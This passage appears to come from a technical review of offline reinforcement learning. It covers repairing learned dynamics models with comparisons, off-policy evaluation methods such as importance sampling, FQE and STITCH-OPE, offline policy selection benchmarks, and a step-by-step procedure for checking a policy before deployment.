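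One comparison contains much less information than a recorded transition. In small puzzle environments, models trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match or beat the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a model already trained on a batch and collects comparisons mostly for states where an ensemble's predictions differ. It compares single transitions because errors accumulate in longer rollouts and make comparisons harder to interpret.

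Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes, with 500 recorded transitions for each model in the ensemble and then 1,600 comparisons. The percentages of transitions that the models predicted correctly were:

| Maze | Before repair | Comparisons from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

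On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, comparisons from random states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. The advantage of asking about uncertain states only partly carried over to continuous control. On two simple control tasks, random states gave better models when training included many updates, possibly because disagreement within the ensemble predicted error less well there.

In these experiments, a program rather than people made every comparison by checking which transition was closer to the true one, so the labels contained none of the mistakes people would make. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured only prediction error and uncertainty. They did not train policies in the repaired models, so it remains unknown whether the repairs would raise real returns.

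RENEW needs no further real transitions, and a fixed batch can supply both the initial model and the starting states. However, the human judgements it uses add information from outside the batch, and they reveal some errors better than others. People can easily see that a robot should not pass through a wall. But a simulated firm push that leaves the pole upright looks realistic, so people watching such pushes one at a time would not notice that the pole should fall after 10% of them instead of 1%.

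## Testing a policy before it is deployed

Every remedy so far has a setting that someone must choose, such as the weight of a penalty, the length of the rollouts or the size of the policy network. Choosing it by the training score does not work. Lowering MOPO's penalty weight, for instance, can only raise the best score a policy can reach in the model, so choosing the weight by that score would always remove the penalty.

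Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in doesn't help. If the simulator leaves out wheel slip, firm pushes will look as good in the test as they did in training. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from recordings of other policies.

### Tuning in the real environment

On benchmarks, researchers usually avoid the problem by testing policies in the "real" environment, which is also a simulation and is easy to run. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) write in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that in many papers researchers do this without reporting how many trials they used. Nobody seems to have counted these papers, but Ni and colleagues also call testing in the real environment common practice, and they tuned NEUBAY this way.

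When researchers choose a method's settings by testing every candidate policy in the real environment, the published score shows how well the method does with that testing, which a hospital cannot do. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because one team may have tried five settings and another fifty. Some model-based methods also use the real environment's rule for ending an episode instead of learning it from the batch.

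To measure the effect of tuning, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per method on each of nine batches, with settings drawn at random from a fixed range. They then simulated a tester who has eight of these policies and can try one per episode. After each episode, they recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best so far.

No method did well on every batch. Outside the locomotion tasks, MOPO, MOReL and a related model-based method never ranked higher than sixth out of ten, and they failed to beat plain imitation no matter how many trials the tester had. In their original papers, these methods were tested only on locomotion.

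More trials sometimes led to a worse choice at first. On the Hopper medium batch, some policies had a mediocre average return but occasionally produced an excellent episode, and a tester who saw one would prefer the wrong policy. This became more likely as the tester tried more of the policies once each.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a policy's value without a model or a Q-function. It gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If π is the new policy and β the behaviour policy, the weight of an episode is

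w = [π(a₀ | s₀)/β(a₀ | s₀)] · [π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁)] · …

with one factor per step, and the estimate is

V̂(π) = average over recorded episodes of (w · return)

The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. The estimate is right on average if β has some chance of taking every action that π might take.

Its weakness is the variance. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy is deterministic. Each factor is then 1/0.5 = 2 if the recorded action matches the new policy's choice, and 0 if it doesn't. One mismatch removes the whole episode from the estimate. With 10,000 episodes and γ = 0.99, the numbers are:

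| Episode length | Episodes that match throughout | Expected matches | Share of the value of never falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1 in 32 | 313 | 5% |
| 10 steps | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 steps | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 100 steps | 1 in 10³⁰ | almost 0 | 63% |

With 20-step episodes, there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 episodes match the tested policy's actions at every step, which makes the estimate 0. If one does match, its weight of about a million makes the estimate 105 times that episode's return. These two outcomes average out to the right value, but neither is useful. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This prevents the inflated estimate, but the result still depends on a single episode, and it is undefined (0/0) when no episode matches.

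Short episodes make the estimate less variable, but they measure only short-run return. Five-step episodes provide about 300 matches but cover only 5% of the value. A policy that lets the cart drift slowly to the end of the track would look perfect in all of them. An evaluator could add an estimated value for the last state, but that brings back the bootstrapping that importance sampling is used to avoid.

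The method works better for policies close to the behaviour policy. If the operator pushes gently 100 times out of 104, about 46% of 20-step episodes contain only gentle pushes, which provides plenty of data for evaluating a policy that always pushes gently. But the behaviour policy's action probabilities are often unknown, and errors in estimating them multiply across steps. If each estimate is 5% too low, the weight of a 20-step episode is about 2.8 times its correct value.

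### Fitted Q-evaluation and separate models

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the product of ratios by learning the Q-values of the policy under test:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

FQE estimates the policy's value by averaging Q over recorded starting states, using the actions the policy would take there. It needs only separate transitions and no knowledge of β. Its update doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it doesn't select the most overrated action each time. However, earlier training may already have selected such actions for π, and if the batch lacks them, their values depend on how the network generalises. In preliminary tests, Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that FQE often diverged on policies trained with CQL (*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, 2025).

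FQE and dynamics models trained for evaluation also have settings, such as network size and learning rate. If we use these methods to tune the policy, we need another way to choose their settings. Liu and colleagues study how to use recorded data to choose among several candidate simulators or Q-functions.

A common way to choose a simulator is to measure the distance between each recorded next state and one that the simulator generates. This can favour the wrong simulator when outcomes are random. Suppose firm pushes drop the real pole 10% of the time, and count a state as 0 if the pole is up and 1 if it has fallen. A perfect simulator differs from the recording in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, because its falls happen at different times from the real ones. A simulator in which the pole never falls differs in only 10%. The test would select the second simulator, in which firm pushes have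 a value of 100 instead of 9.2. Comparing the probabilities that the simulators assign to the recorded outcomes would avoid this, but most complex simulators don't provide probabilities.

Liu and colleagues propose a test that checks the Bellman equation instead. For each candidate Qᵢ and each recorded transition, it calculates the error

δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γ · Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

For the correct Q-function, the error δᵢ averages to zero but varies from one transition to the next, so squaring it would penalise ordinary randomness. The test instead multiplies δᵢ by the values of each candidate in turn, averages each product over the data, and scores Qᵢ by the largest average in magnitude. It then selects the candidate with the lowest score.

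The experiments used versions of Hopper with 15 strengths of gravity and 15 levels of noise, and 3,200 recorded transitions. Choosing by distance did badly when the real environment was very noisy. The new test avoided such large failures, though it was not always the most accurate. Its guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct, and the errors of all the methods grew as the candidates moved further from the truth. Most methods became less accurate as data from a very different policy replaced data from the policy under test.

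### Joining short segments

*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) evaluates policies over long episodes by generating short segments and joining them end to end. It trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in several stages, on short segments of the recordings. The model generates a whole segment at once from a starting state, and the segment's last state becomes the start of the next. Eight steps per segment worked best, so a 768-step episode consists of 96 segments. A separate network predicts the rewards.

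Because the model learns from the behaviour policy's data, STITCH-OPE steers its output towards the new policy. At each stage of generation, the method shifts the segment towards actions likely under the new policy and, less strongly, away from actions likely under the behaviour policy. Without the second shift, the generated segments can stay too close to the recorded ones.

The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. STITCH-OPE has a theoretical advantage because the exponent in its error bound is the length of a segment instead. The bound contains κ raised to that length, where κ is the largest ratio π/β for any action. In the coin-tossing example κ is 2, so the factor for an eight-step segment is 2⁸ = 256, however long the episode.

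Goli and colleagues compared seven methods on five simulated tasks. Each of the three D4RL tasks had ten policies to evaluate. They measured the error in the estimated values, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, and the return lost by picking the policy with the highest estimate. STITCH-OPE was best in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Its rank correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.96, compared with −0.03 to 0.89 for FQE.

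They also varied the length of the evaluation on Hopper. The following figures are logarithms of the typical error, so lower is better:

| Steps | Importance sampling | FQE | One-step dynamics model | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.82 | −2.23 | −3.66 | −4.34 |
| 256 | −2.04 | −1.36 | −2.98 | −3.19 |
| 1,000 | −0.81 | −0.69 | −1.24 | −1.61 |

The errors grow partly because longer episodes have larger returns, but importance sampling also fell from second among six methods at 128 steps to fifth at 256.

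Since the segments are short, 16-step recordings might be enough to train the diffusion model, but these experiments used the standard D4RL batches, which contain much longer episodes. If the new policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never took, the model may generate impossible segments, which would bias the estimate.

### Predicting long-run value from a short trial

Sometimes evaluators can run a new policy briefly but cannot wait for its long-term results. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) combines the new policy's first steps with complete records of older policies. Its simpler method, SLEV, trains a network on the older records to predict an episode's full return from the states in its first few steps, then applies the network to the first steps of the new policy. The new policy may use actions that no older policy took, as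 long as they lead to familiar states and the reward depends only on the state.

One test used a simulator of HIV treatment with 200 steps of five days each. The older data came from 70 policies that always gave at least one of two types of drug, while the 40 new policies could also give neither. A second test simulated dialysis patients over 30 months, with 200 older policies and 40 new ones that could prescribe doses outside the earlier range. Using data from as little as 2.5% of the full period, SLEV predicted long-run returns more accurately than FQE and simple extrapolation of the early rewards.

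A third test, with data from real batteries, showed how much SLEV depends on the older records. SLEV had to predict from a battery's first five charging cycles whether it would last more than 550. When trained on 41 batteries, it was right 86.7% of the time. When Nam and colleagues removed the batteries that had lasted 700 cycles or more, leaving 24, its accuracy fell to 26.5%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

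The second method, SLED, learns from the older records how states usually develop, then adjusts a few parameters to fit the new policy's first steps. This works if the new policy changes the dynamics only in simple ways. SLED was right 74.6% of the time with either training set.

Both methods need some recordings that run to the end, even if those come from other policies, so neither can make up for a batch in which every recording is short.

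### Choosing the best policy offline

Choosing among policies requires only their correct order, not their exact values. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether off-policy evaluation can rank policies correctly. Its benchmark has 52 tasks, including robot control, stock trading, energy storage and sales promotion. Most of the data come from cautious, nearly deterministic policies, as they would in a working business.

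They trained seven algorithms with various settings and chose the best policy from each in three ways: by 1,000 real test episodes, by FQE and by weighted importance sampling. The last two used separate test data. The comparison also included the policy already in use, without the small random variations added during data collection. The average ranks among ten methods, where 1 is best, included:

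| Method | Chosen by real tests | Chosen by FQE | Chosen by weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Imitation | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Policy already in use | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| MOPO | 7.69 | 8.13 | 7.88 |

When policies were selected using real tests, CQL was clearly the best method and the only one significantly better than imitation. With either kind of offline selection, its lead disappeared, and imitation and the existing policy ranked slightly higher. CQL had evidently produced good policies, but the evaluators often failed to select them, and both gave some very poor policies high estimates. A bad choice matters less for imitation, because its candidates all copy the same behaviour.

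*NeoRL-2*, a 2025 follow-up, makes the tasks harder with delayed effects, outside disturbances and smaller datasets. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that TD3+BC, which stays close to the recorded actions, performed best among the established methods on these tasks.

Selection methods have improved somewhat since then. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble of dynamics models, runs the policy in each, and uses the median return to estimate the policy's value. It also compares the models' prediction error on the data with how much the models disagree with each other. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the ensemble is overconfident and its value estimates are not very reliable.

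In their tests, this estimate was off by an average of 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. The HalfCheetah average leaves out batches for which the ensemble failed the check for overconfidence. Fellows and colleagues also collected their data to cover a wide range of behaviour, whereas many real batches cover a narrower range. They trained the policies in the same ensemble that they used for the estimate, so any error that a policy learned to exploit would also raise that policy's estimate.

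A second method, TOReL, uses the estimates only to choose settings for other algorithms. This check can be more independent because algorithms such as IQL never use the dynamics models in training. The estimates had a strong, statistically significant correlation with real returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. In a direct comparison on ten tasks, TOReL had such a correlation on six, FQE on four and importance sampling on one. Finding equally good settings by real trials took 16,000 steps on HalfCheetah and 36,000 on Hopper. Offline selection can therefore save many trials, but it was not a reliable guide on about a third of the 28 tasks.

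### A procedure for checking a policy

No single estimate is reliable enough to justify deployment, but several checks together can catch different errors.

1. **Split the data by episode before training.** Neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical, so a random split of transitions would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Keep some episodes for choosing among the finished policies and others for estimating the value of the chosen one, since the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. This can reveal overfitting to particular episodes. It cannot reveal errors that all the recordings share, such as a faulty sensor or an unrecorded reason for giving a treatment.

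2. **Check coverage.** Count how often the recorded actions agree with the new policy's choices in similar states, and for how many steps in a row. Then run the policy in a model and note when it first reaches states unlike the recorded ones. With only 4 firm pushes among 104, this check would raise doubts about the firm policy whatever its estimated value. It cannot show whether an unfamiliar action is good or bad, and a model with wrong dynamics may keep the policy in familiar states that it would leave in reality.

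3. **Compare estimated and observed returns for the behaviour policy.** Apply the evaluator to a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour, and compare the result with the returns in held-out episodes. If the recordings are short, compare returns over the same number of steps. A large difference reveals a basic fault, such as treating truncation as termination. A small one says little about a policy that behaves differently. In the simulator without wheel slip, the operator's mixture of pushes has a value of 34.0, against 30.4 in reality. With 100 complete episodes, the standard error is about 2.2, so this difference could easily be chance, although the simulator overrates firm pushes more than fivefold.

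4. **Test the policy in models that played no part in its training.** Use a different type of model as well as different data, and include long rollouts in which the policy reacts to each simulated state. If the return falls sharply, the policy may have exploited errors in its training simulator. If it doesn't, the models may still share an error. Two models that both leave out wheel slip will agree about firm pushes.

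5. **Begin with a limited real trial.** Decide in advance when to stop and return to the old policy. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns holding buses at stops to keep their spacing regular, proposes ranking policies by the average value their own Q-networks give them, running the best few in practice and keeping the one that performs best. An overrated policy can rank high on such a list, so the estimates from the earlier checks are a better basis for choosing which policies to try. Each policy also needs several episodes, since a single lucky one can mislead. A real trial can reveal errors from any source, including ones that nobody thought to simulate, but it can miss rare or late failures. Thirty trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.
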